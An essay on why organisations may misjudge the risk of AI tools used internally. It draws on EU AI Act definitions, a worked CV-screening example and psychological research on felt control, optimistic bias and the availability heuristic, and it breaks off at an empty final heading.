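# Why organisations misjudge the risk of the AI they use internally

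## What internal AI use is, and why it is assumed to be safe

Internal AI use is the use of an AI system by the staff or automated processes of the organisation that runs it. A bank's coding assistant and a program that ranks its job applications are both internal uses, but a chatbot on its public website is not. Much of organisations' AI use is internal. In 2025 CIO Dive reported that about three quarters of the 266 AI uses that 50 large banks had announced were for employees. Among European insurers' generative AI uses, the share was 64%, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

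Many organisations regard such uses as a safe place to start. Mudit Gupta, a partner at the consultancy EY, said at the banking panel covered by CIO Dive that firms start with productivity "because it's low risk". When the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 member firms, responded by asking the regulator to distinguish "high-impact and/or client-facing AI" from "low-risk and/or internal AI" (ASIFMA, 2026). This wording almost equates "internal" with "low-risk". Later in the response, ASIFMA is more careful and says that whether a tool is internal should inform a risk assessment but not settle it.

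The careful position is hard to fault, but research on risk perception gives some reason to doubt that organisations keep to it. People tend to judge a danger to be smaller when they feel in control of it and when they seldom see the harm it does. Both conditions seem common where staff run an AI system themselves.

### Three meanings of "internal"

The word "internal" conflates who built a system, who operates it and whom it affects. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. An organisation can be both, because "putting into service" includes supply for its own use. The Act also mentions "affected persons", but as the Austrian regulator RTR points out, they are not among its defined actors, so an inventory of AI systems that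 lists only providers and deployers will leave them out.

An organisation whose staff operate an AI system may not have built it. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, examined the inventory of AI uses that United States federal agencies must publish. Among the systems with a recorded source, agencies had bought 37%, built 36% themselves and combined the two approaches for 27%. He also sorted 1,140 of the uses by purpose and placed about 72% under "efficiency", which included work such as automation and cost reduction. He based this sorting on the inventory's topic labels and counted law enforcement, health and human resources as efficiency. A tool in these areas can save an agency time while its errors affect suspects, patients or job applicants, so the 72% is not the share of uses whose effects stay inside the agency.

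A system can be internal in the sense that only employees use it and still affect people outside the organisation. Suppose a company buys a CV-screening tool, which 12 recruiters in its personnel department operate. Over a year, 20,000 people from outside the company apply for jobs. The tool scores every CV, the recruiters open the 1,000 with the highest scores, and the company rejects the other 19,000 applicants. If 800 of the applicants are well suited to the work and the tool puts a quarter of them below the cut, 200 people lose an interview they should have had, and nobody at the company has read their applications. A risk form that records only the number of users will list 12 people and leave out the 20,000 applicants.

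European regulators classify such a tool by its effect. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples for the AI Act, lists a system that ranks candidates for a firm's recruiters as high-risk, even though the recruiters may override it, because its scores are the main input to their decision. *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, likewise concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification. If the same 12 recruiters also used AI to schedule interviews, the Commission would exempt that system because it performs a narrow procedural task. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

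An AI use is not harmless just because its effects stay inside the organisation. The Commission also considers a scheduler high-risk if it ranks a company's own workers and gives the lower-ranked ones less important and possibly fewer shifts. A desk-booking tool for the same workers is not in the high-risk category.

### Ordinary organisations and frontier laboratories

Internal use takes place in two settings. Ordinary organisations, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, mostly use AI for work that has nothing to do with AI. Frontier laboratories, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general models and use them on their own research and code, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Research on the laboratories defines internal use more narrowly, as an organisation's use of AI it built itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*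 (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes unreleased models and also released ones that staff run with wider access or weaker filters. The dangers also differ between the two settings. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), ordinary off-the-shelf AI is mostly less likely to pose severe risks when a company uses it internally, because its abilities are limited and narrow. Severe risks here are harms on the scale of a society losing control of AI, so a screening tool that wrongly rejects 200 people would hardly count. *Risk Reporting* mainly covers deliberate harm by a model or an employee and sets aside plain errors such as faulty code. Plain errors are most of the worry in an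 ordinary organisation, so evidence from one setting needs some care when applied to the other.

### The case for internal use being safer

There are good reasons to expect internal AI use to be safer than public use, other things being equal. Each reason depends on a condition that an organisation can check.

An organisation can train its own staff, log what they do and discipline those who break the rules, but it can do little of this with strangers on the internet. Kwon and Casper say this is why laboratories accept weaker safeguards on internal systems, where the company controls the environment and the users are employees. This argument depends on the organisation knowing who uses which tool and on staff following its rules. It fails for shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without management's approval or knowledge. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI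 governance policies* (2026) reports on a survey by the software vendor Zapier, in which 91% of executives said their organisations had such policies. The 79% reflects executives' beliefs in a vendor-commissioned survey, so it does not measure how often staff break rules, but it suggests that many executives doubt these conditions hold in their own firms. Kwon and Casper also note that even a known and loyal user can do damage by writing a bad prompt.

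An internal tool is less exposed to anonymous attackers than a public chatbot because a login limits who can operate it. But a login doesn't stop outsiders from manipulating the tool through the material it processes, or insiders from misusing it. In the screening example, 20,000 strangers write the text that the tool reads, and any of them can word a CV, or hide a line in it, to raise the score. Outsiders can manipulate a tool that reads invoices or incoming email in the same way. Delaney and colleagues also warn that an employee with privileged access may work with a foreign government or a criminal group.

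Internal use is also assumed to be safe because staff review the AI's answers. They can recognise a poor answer and have reason to report it. Sabry Tozin, an engineering executive at LinkedIn, told Fortune (2024) that employees are the best place to start because they are more willing than customers to report what works and what does not. LinkedIn also finds employees somewhat more tolerant of the AI's mistakes, which makes trials easier but may also mean that they report fewer of them.

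Review works as a safeguard when the reviewers see the outputs that matter, know enough to spot a wrong one and take the time to look. People often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. The 12 recruiters will notice an unsuitable candidate whom the tool has ranked near the top, at the interview if not before, but they will miss the 200 good candidates below the cut. To find them, the recruiters would have to read every CV, which is the work the company bought the tool to avoid. At three minutes per CV, that would take 1,000 hours, or about 83 hours for each recruiter.

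Finally, an organisation can correct an internal error before it affects anyone outside. If an AI assistant puts a wrong figure into a draft memo and a colleague catches it before the memo goes to a client, the error takes only a few minutes to fix. This works only if there is a pause between the output and its consequence, someone notices the error during that pause, and the correction undoes the harm. Drafts usually meet these conditions, but automatic rejection emails do not, and a wrongly rejected candidate looks the same to the organisation as a rightly rejected one. In the laboratories, the pause may disappear altogether. Kwon and Casper argue that when one AI system can call on others, change their code and launch training runs, no single checkpoint catches the combined risk.

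Some uses meet all of these conditions. For example, a bot that answers new employees' questions about the holiday policy deserves a low risk rating, because only staff use it, the text it draws on comes from the personnel department, and an employee who gets a wrong answer will probably find out and complain.

### When a low rating is a misjudgement

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, as opposed to the best available estimate. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to calculate the expected number of harms. Suppose the head of recruitment believes that the tool overlooks 2% of the 800 well-suited applicants, or 16 people. If the best estimate is 200, she has misjudged the risk by the difference, 184 people. If she also estimates 200 but decides that the hours saved are worth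 it, others may object to her priorities, but she has not misjudged the risk.

Felt control is the belief that one can prevent or correct a bad outcome, whether or not one can. Actual control is the measured ability to prevent, detect or reverse it. The recruiters may have high felt control because they can override any score. Their actual control over wrongful rejections is the share they prevent or reverse, which in the example is zero. Visibility of harm is how likely people are to notice, record and talk about a harm once it has happened. It is very low here because a rejected applicant does not know how the tool scored the others, and the company does not know what it missed.

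To estimate the risk, the company could have its recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores, and count how many applicants they would have invited. Without such a test, it has nothing to compare its risk rating with. A low rating alone therefore does not show a misjudgement. A firm that rates its internal uses as less risky than its customer-facing ones has not necessarily misjudged the internal uses either. That order may be right, or the firm may be overrating the customer-facing uses.

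A risk rating also may not reflect what anyone believes. ASIFMA's members would have less to do if regulators accepted internal tools as low-risk, and a manager who has doubts may still tick "low" to avoid a longer form. Ratings are therefore fairly indirect evidence of perceived risk.

### The explanation as a chain of claims

The psychological explanation of why organisations misjudge internal AI consists of four claims, and it needs all of them:

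1. Organisations rate internal use as low risk.
2. The rating is too low, measured against the best estimate of the danger.
3. Felt control and low visibility of harm are what lower it.
4. These effects, which psychologists know mainly from individuals, carry over to organisations.

Any step in this chain could be wrong. If organisations are right to rate internal use as low risk, there is no error to explain. If their ratings are too low, the cause may be something other than a feeling of control, such as the money a firm saves by asking fewer questions, or a misreading of the law. *The Top Five AI Risks Companies Still Get Wrong*, from the compliance vendor NAVEX, describes companies that assume internal use falls outside privacy law, and others that take the absence of enforcement as a sign that a practice is compliant. A company of either sort could underrate the risk of its internal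 AI without anyone in it feeling especially in control.

A recruiter's impression of the screening tool usually passes through a form, a committee and the control functions before it becomes the company's rating. The control functions are the departments that check the rest of the organisation: compliance, risk management and internal audit. The reviewers may have no attachment to the tool and may correct the recruiter's overconfidence. But if they depend on the recruiter for nearly everything they know about the tool, they are likely to approve the same mistake.

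## Psychological studies of felt control and perceived risk

The idea that a danger seems smaller to people who feel in control of it comes from research on individuals. Its best-known source is a series of surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which people compared many hazards. These surveys support the idea less than one might expect, and experiments that vary how much control people have support it somewhat more.

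### Rating many hazards

In the psychometric method, people rate a long list of hazards on the same scales, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978) applied this method to 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands.

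The participants who judged risk ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from each. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so an item that seemed twice as risky scored 20. All participants also rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics, such as how familiar the risk is, how much people dread it and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. For controllability, they judged how far someone exposed to the hazard could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence".

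The researchers then averaged the ratings over participants, giving each hazard one score per scale. Many scales rose and fell together. Factor analysis, which replaces such overlapping scales with a few combined ones, reduced the nine scales to two factors. The first, dread risk, is high for hazards that people see as catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, unknown risk, reflects how new and poorly understood a hazard seems. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), lack of control became part of the dread factor.

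In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Only 33 rated risk, while the others rated benefits. The risk ratings put the hazards in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Two factors similar to the original ones accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales, compared with 80% in 1978.

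Controllability, however, had almost no correlation with perceived risk in 1978 (−0.04). In 2013 participants rated handguns as more controllable than X-rays (4.9 against 3.5) but also as riskier (77 against 20). When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight characteristics constant, more controllable hazards even had higher perceived risk. This last result deserves little weight because it comes from nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards. Involuntary hazards, for example, were nearly always uncontrollable too, so few pairs of hazards differed in control alone. Control may still affect perceived risk indirectly, since in 2013 participants tended to dread the hazards they considered uncontrollable.

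The dread factor could instead explain low risk ratings of internal AI. A CV-screening tool does not kill people and probably frightens few of its users. They might rate it as low-risk whoever operated it, in which case felt control would add little to the explanation.

### Averages and individuals

Hazards that people dread more on average also get higher average risk ratings, but the person who most dreads nuclear power may not think it riskier than other people do. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether the correlation holds for individuals in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, using ratings from 95 laypeople. For each of 30 hazards, they correlated individuals' risk ratings with their other ratings of that hazard, then averaged the correlations across hazards.

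| Characteristic | Correlation with perceived risk, across 30 hazards | Mean correlation across individuals, within one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (likelihood that a mishap is fatal) | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Familiarity | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Controllability | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For dread this share is 46% across hazards, but only about 4% across individuals.

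Much of the gap arises because averaging reduces noise. If each person's rating has a random error of about 2 points, the average of 95 ratings has an error of about 0.2. Averaging also removes real disagreement between people, which is what a study of individuals needs to explain.

The individual correlations are probably too low, though. Careless answers lower them, and they cannot show an effect of dread if everyone dreads a hazard equally. Slovic and colleagues cite a study by Gardner and others that avoided the second problem by recruiting 367 people with very different views of nuclear power, including environmental campaigners and nuclear engineers. Many of the patterns found across hazards also held across these individuals.

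Both columns are close to zero for controllability, so averaging has not hidden a strong effect. But the surveys don't test whether the same tool seems safer to someone with more control over it, which is the question that matters in an organisation. To test this, researchers have to vary control while keeping the hazard the same.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that features of skilled activities, such as choice and involvement, would make people overconfident in games of pure chance.

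*The Deployment of Personal Luck* describes Ellen Langer's best-known experiment, in which an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at their workplaces. Some buyers chose their ticket, and the experimenter handed one to each of the others. Before the draw, the experimenter asked the buyers how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen asked for nearly four and a half times as much as the others, although choosing a ticket did not improve its chances of winning.

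Clark and Wohl (2021) report that Langer also varied how involved participants were with their lottery tickets. Some dealt with their ticket over several days and others only on the day they bought it. Langer then offered to exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds. In the more involved group, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The more involved participants were also more confident of winning.

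People may ask a high price for a lottery ticket because they like the one they picked or fear the regret of giving away a winner, so the price doesn't prove that they overestimate their chances. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to swap one lottery ticket for another, and fewer than half agreed. Over 90% agreed to the same offer with pens. The researchers' controls ruled out inflated estimates of the odds and pointed to regret. Langer's effect may also be unreliable. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate the effect in four experiments and failed each time.

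*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the most thorough test, with 17 preregistered experiments and 10,825 participants. In one experiment, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won if the winning number was among them. On a nine-point scale, those who chose rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In another, participants could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

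Choice occasionally seemed to have an effect, which Klusowski and colleagues attribute to beliefs people already held. Suppose 30 people in 100 already believe that the middle one of three tickets is luckier. If they can choose, all 30 take that ticket and feel lucky. If the experimenter assigns tickets at random, only about ten of them get it. The group that chose will be more confident on average, even though choosing changed nobody's beliefs.

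*Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, gives a more favourable picture. It reports a weighted mean effect of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If this is in standard deviations, as is usual, the average person in the conditions meant to induce the illusion scored higher than about 73% of people in the comparison conditions. The pooled experiments tested many influences besides choice, so the later null results for choice do not directly contradict this figure. But the experiments also measured such different outcomes that the meta-analysis suggests they may concern several phenomena, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.62 as the size of one well-understood effect.

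Lotteries are a poor model of an AI tool because nobody can influence a draw, whereas a recruiter who overrides an AI tool's score does change the result. She may still overestimate how much she changes it.

### Drivers and passengers

Driving is a closer comparison, because a driver has real but incomplete control. Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed 96 drivers the same video footage, filmed from behind the wheel, and asked half to imagine that they were driving and half that they were passengers. Starkey and Charlton (2020) report in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* that the imagined drivers chose speeds 9.97 km/h above that of the video, and the imagined passengers 6.32 km/h above it.

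The difference of 3.65 km/h supports the explanation, but it could be due to chance. Horswill and McKenna also measured following distance, overtaking and the gaps in traffic that people would accept, and found no significant difference on any of them. With four independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will show a difference by luck is about 19%. Speed also measures risk-taking rather than perceived risk. People might drive faster than they would like to be driven because they enjoy it, without thinking it any safer.

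In a study by Starkey and Charlton, 13 people drove a 180 km route in New Zealand, 10 rode it as passengers while a researcher drove, and 14 watched videos of it. All rated the risk from 1 to 10 at the same 13 places. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the video observers the highest.

The gap between drivers and observers was statistically significant, but these groups differed in more than control. Drivers have to attend to the road, which may leave them less attention for judging risk, and the observers watched a video, which is not much like being in a car. The passengers are the better comparison because they were on the same roads. They also rated the risk higher than the drivers did, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.075). The drivers were also about seven years older than the passengers on average and had held a licence for longer. It is also unclear from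 the ratings whether the drivers underestimated the danger or the others overestimated it.

### Felt control and optimistic bias

Optimistic bias is judging one's own risk to be lower than that of comparable people. Researchers can measure it with a single question, such as whether people think they are more or less likely than the average person of their age and sex to have a car accident. They can also ask people to estimate their own risk and the average person's separately, then subtract one from the other. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates*, recommend separate questions because a single answer cannot show whether people underrate their own risk or overrate other people's.

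*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) pooled 27 independent samples and found that people who felt more control over an event were also more optimistic about avoiding it. The strength of the relationship varied with participants' nationality, student status and risk status, and with how researchers measured the bias. An earlier version of the analysis, with 21 studies, found a correlation of 0.49, which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe as large.

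They also reviewed the few studies that had asked separately about people's own risk and the risk to others. Felt control correlated mainly with lower estimates of one's own risk, and more weakly and less consistently with estimates for other people. The correlations were modest, ranging from −0.14 to −0.28 in three groups of people who judged their chances of HIV infection and reaching −0.33 among Dutch secondary-school pupils who judged five dangers, including cancer and a drinking problem.

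A correlation of this kind can arise without any bias. Someone who always uses condoms has more control over their risk of HIV infection than someone who does not, and is right to estimate that risk as lower. To show that the feeling of control lowers the estimate, researchers would have to change the feeling without changing the risk. As of Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's 2001 review, no published study of optimistic bias had done this.

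Klein and Kunda found that people prefer risks they can control to less dangerous ones they cannot, because they think they are better than others at controlling dangerous outcomes. If managers reason the same way, a company could prefer a tool that its own staff operate to a safer one that an outside supplier runs.

### Is the optimism a statistical artefact?

Harris and Hahn argued in 2011 that some of what psychologists had counted as optimistic bias comes from how they measured it. When an event is rare, most people really are at below-average risk, so most members of a group can say they are without being biased. Psychologists usually infer bias from such answers because a whole group cannot be at less than average risk.

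A group can appear optimistic about a risk even when nobody in it has made a mistake. Suppose a disease will strike five people in 100, and everyone knows whether they will get it. The average risk is 5%. Asked to rate their own risk from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 95 people who will stay healthy might reasonably answer −1, because their risk of zero is only a little below 5%. The other five answer +3, the maximum. The mean answer is −0.8, which looks like optimism.

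Separate questions remove this problem. The 95 people give their own risk as 0% and the other five give theirs as 100%, so the average is the correct 5%. But a small sample can still mislead, since 20 people drawn at random would include none of the 5% who are at risk about 36% of the time.

Taylor and Shepperd, in an experiment that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe, told students that they would be tested for a medical condition. The students were generally optimistic while their results were weeks away. When some who believed that the condition had severe consequences learned that their results would arrive within moments, they rated their own risk as equal to the average student's. The condition's rarity had not changed, so it cannot explain this shift. Anxiety accounted for the shift statistically.

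In a study from the same review, Gerrard and colleagues asked some female Marines to go through their sexual and contraceptive history before estimating their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. These women gave lower estimates than women who had not done so, and their estimates were too low given the pregnancy rate among comparable Marines. Gerrard and colleagues think the exercise drew attention to the precautions the women had taken. A risk form that asks a department to list its safeguards could have a similar effect on the people filling it in, though this study did not test that.

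Some optimistic bias is therefore probably real, but according to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, comparisons with objective data suggest that it comes more from people overestimating others' risk than from underestimating their own. By analogy, a head of recruitment who thinks her screening tool is safer than her competitors' tools may judge her own tool's risk correctly and overestimate the risk of theirs.

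### People who really are in control

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) raised a different objection, that people with a lot of control tend to underestimate it. If people know only roughly how much control they have, their estimates will tend towards the middle of the scale, too high when control is low and too low when it is high. People have no control over a lottery, so any error in their estimates has to be an overestimate. Lottery experiments can therefore make general uncertainty about control look like a general illusion of control. Klusowski and colleagues also list such middling estimates among the alternative explanations for findings that resemble an illusion of control.

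The same tendency could lead one department of a company to overrate a risk and another to underrate it. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff who draft memos with an AI assistant catch 90 of every 100 errors before a memo goes out, but believe they catch 70. They expect 30 errors to get through when only ten do, so they overrate the risk threefold. Now suppose that the recruiters who use the CV-screening tool prevent none of its 200 wrongful rejections, but believe they prevent 30%. They expect 140 wrongful rejections when there are 200, so they underrate the risk.

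An organisation that controls its AI well may still be too cautious if its managers do not feel in control. It may add a second review where the first already catches nearly everything, or keep staff from using a safe tool. A company can test how much control it has by planting known errors in a sample of outputs and counting how many its staff catch. Asking managers whether they feel in control will not show this.

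Overestimating control can still do harm in uses where people have little of it, but the objection means that the psychological explanation should predict underrated risk mainly for those uses, rather than for internal AI in general. A single tool can involve both high-control and low-control uses. The recruiters, for example, catch candidates whom the tool ranks too high, but not those it ranks too low. A single overall judgement of how well they control the tool is likely to be wrong about both uses.

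### Information about AI and felt control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how information about AI changes felt control. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some versions had officials doing the work, and others had AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. Further versions described the same benefits and added a paragraph about one problem:

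- dependence: the state loses its own expertise and cannot easily go back
- contestability: people may be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively
- assessability: nobody can easily see how the AI reaches its decisions

After each description, participants rated two statements from 1 to 7, one about losing control over important government decisions and one about "anonymous forces beyond my control". Higher scores meant a stronger sense of lost control. The mean was 4.14 when officials did the work and 0.36 points higher when AI did the routine parts, yet trust in government also rose, from 3.21 to 3.71. When the description also included a problem, the sense of lost control rose to 5.43 for dependence and assessability and 5.36 for contestability, and trust fell below its level with human officials.

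Information can therefore change how much control people feel they have over AI. If managers are like these respondents, a company might make them less complacent by telling them what they cannot check or reverse. But the three problems had almost the same effect, so participants may have been reacting to bad news in general. However, in a pre-test with 301 people, Wuttke and colleagues found that each paragraph changed the belief it was aimed at. Reading about dependence, for example, made people more likely to agree that the government could no longer function without AI.

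The experiment also measured citizens' sense of control over their government, which differs from an operator's sense of control over a system. The respondents were like the passengers in the driving studies. A recruiter who can override an AI's scores is closer to a driver, and the same AI might increase her sense of control while reducing the applicants'.

### Managers judging AI

Most participants in these studies judged dangers to themselves, such as a crash, an infection or a lost bet. A manager who rates a tool for screening applicants is mostly judging a danger to other people. Optimistic bias concerns how people see their own risk compared with that of others, so it is unclear how it applies when the applicants bear the harm. The manager might be less biased because she has less reason to protect her peace of mind, or she might give the harm less thought.

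Managers may also judge risk using different information from laypeople. Slovic and colleagues found that experts' judgements of risk follow the expected number of deaths per year much more closely than laypeople's do. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th. A manager with good figures on a tool's errors might judge its risk as an expert would, and being in charge might not make them feel any safer.

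The experiments described here involved lottery players, drivers and members of the public. They answered alone and their answers had few practical consequences, whereas a manager's risk rating has practical consequences and colleagues may revise it. Researchers have also looked for an illusion of control in financial traders at work.

Researchers could test the effect of felt control directly by giving managers the same AI tool, with the same error rate, and telling a random half that their own staff will run it and the rest that an outside firm will. If the first group rated the tool as less risky, felt control would be a likely cause, provided that this group also reported more control and both groups expected equally good checks. To find out whether the lower rating was a mistake, the researchers would also need to know how many errors get through under each arrangement.

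## Studies of how visibility changes perceived risk

The psychological explanation relies on felt control and on the claim that a danger seems smaller when people seldom see the harm it does. The psychometric surveys seem to contradict that second claim. In these surveys, hazards score high on "unknown risk" when people consider them new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to take effect, and some of these hazards, such as nuclear power, worry the public a great deal. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Paul Slovic reviewed, people fear a hazard more when it is hard to understand, and even more when it is invisible. This evidence suggests that recruiters would be especially wary of a CV-screening tool whose workings they cannot see.

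But the same list includes a counterexample. The most harmful particles in air pollution are too small to see, yet people fear particulate pollution less than scientists' estimates of the risk would justify, partly because awareness of it is low.

### Unobservable hazards and invisible harms

These findings conflict less if "invisible" has two meanings. A hazard is unobservable when people cannot perceive the dangerous process itself, and a harm is invisible when it goes largely unnoticed afterwards. Radiation is always unobservable, but the harm it does can be widely reported or go unnoticed.

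Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, describe public responses to two hazards. In 1979 a widely reported accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released radioactivity that they think is unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident still led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, arouses little public interest, although they consider it a significant and well-documented hazard. A lung cancer caused by radon looks like any other lung cancer.

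Radon is also natural, unlike reactor radiation, and people tend to fear natural hazards less. Particulate pollution is a useful comparison because much of it is man-made and it still arouses little fear. But these are only a few examples, and they differ in too many ways to show that the visibility of harm explains why people fear some hazards less.

Kasperson and colleagues' idea of "signal value" suggests how the two kinds of invisibility might interact. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people believe they understand trains. A small reactor accident can cause great alarm, because people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the hazard. An unobservable hazard may therefore cause more concern than an observable one after an accident draws attention to it, but little concern before. Psychometric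 surveys draw attention to every hazard they list, so they cannot show how much people worry about a hazard when nothing has brought it to their attention.

The unknown risk factor also predicts perceived risk less well than its name suggests. In the surveys, perceived risk was much more closely related to dread than to familiarity.

The CV-screening tool is an unobservable hazard, and its harms are nearly invisible. If this interpretation is right, its users will worry little about it until a case of harm becomes known, for instance through a lawsuit, and may then become more alarmed than they would about a simpler tool with the same error rate.

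### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. Someone estimating the divorce rate in their town, for example, might think of divorces among people they know. This often works, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall, which may explain why people underrate harms they seldom see.

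Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. According to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a 2016 project found the same bias among about 2,900 participants, with a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation.

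Another of their experiments more closely resembles a manager's attempt to remember incidents. Participants listened to 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Participants asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 participants judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

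These experiments do not show whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they recall. Later researchers tried to separate the two, but their results are in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, can fully explain 200 significant findings in favour of a separate effect of ease. The distinction matters little for organisations, because a manager who has heard of only a few incidents will tend to give a low estimate either way.

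### Judged causes of death

The best-known application of availability to risk is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In this study, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. For each pair, they chose the more likely cause and estimated how many times more likely it was. They usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some striking errors. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

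In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 people to estimate how many people die from each cause per year. They told one group, as a reference point, that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000. The table compares that group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers) with official figures and with the researchers' count of deaths reported in a local newspaper.

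| Cause of death | Official deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths counted in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whether or not the causes were dramatic. Even for homicide, they gave less than half the true figure. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore fitted a curve of people's typical estimate for a cause of a given frequency, and examined how far each cause lay from it. Estimates were 2.1 times the curve's value for homicide and about a third of it for diabetes. The number of deaths from a cause that the newspaper reported predicted these deviations better than any other single measure.

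They also tried to correct the errors. In one experiment they warned 30 students that publicity and memorable cases distort such judgements, and asked them to avoid this. These students did no better than others who had received no warning. In a second experiment they asked students to improve on earlier participants' wrong answers. Students came closer to the truth 53.8% of the time with an explanation of the likely causes of error, and 52.4% of the time without one. Reminding managers that some AI errors go unseen may be equally ineffective unless the managers also learn how many there are.

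### Newspapers or acquaintances

The conclusion that people overestimate dramatic dangers because the media report them, a textbook example of availability, has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 estimates together with two newer data sets that included measures of media coverage, one from 45 people in Germany and one from 85 people in Switzerland (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012). He ranked the causes of death by official frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates, then checked whether dramatic causes ranked too high.

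Dramatic causes ranked too high in media coverage in all three sets, but in people's estimates only in the 1978 data. The combined results from the three sets were about seven times as likely if people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes in the same way as if they misjudged them differently. When Pachur added eight sets without media data, the evidence still leaned against a difference but was inconclusive.

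People's estimates followed the number of cases they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances. This held in all three sets, even after Pachur controlled for official frequency and media coverage. Media coverage had no reliable independent influence on the combined estimates. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the news and rely on those from their own lives. This may be sensible, since personally known cases were a somewhat better guide to the official ranking than media coverage was.

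Pachur's results therefore cast doubt on the role of publicity, but not on the broader idea that people judge risk by the cases they know. If this also holds for AI, managers' judgement of its risk will depend on whether they know anyone it harms. The applicants the screening tool wrongly rejects are mostly strangers to the recruiter. Even if she knew some of them, they would be a worse guide to the tool's errors than acquaintances are to causes of death, because they could seldom tell her that the rejection was a mistake.

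These studies measured people's estimates of how often something happened, which are only one part of perceived risk. Pachur notes that media coverage may still affect how risky a hazard feels.

### Amplification and attenuation

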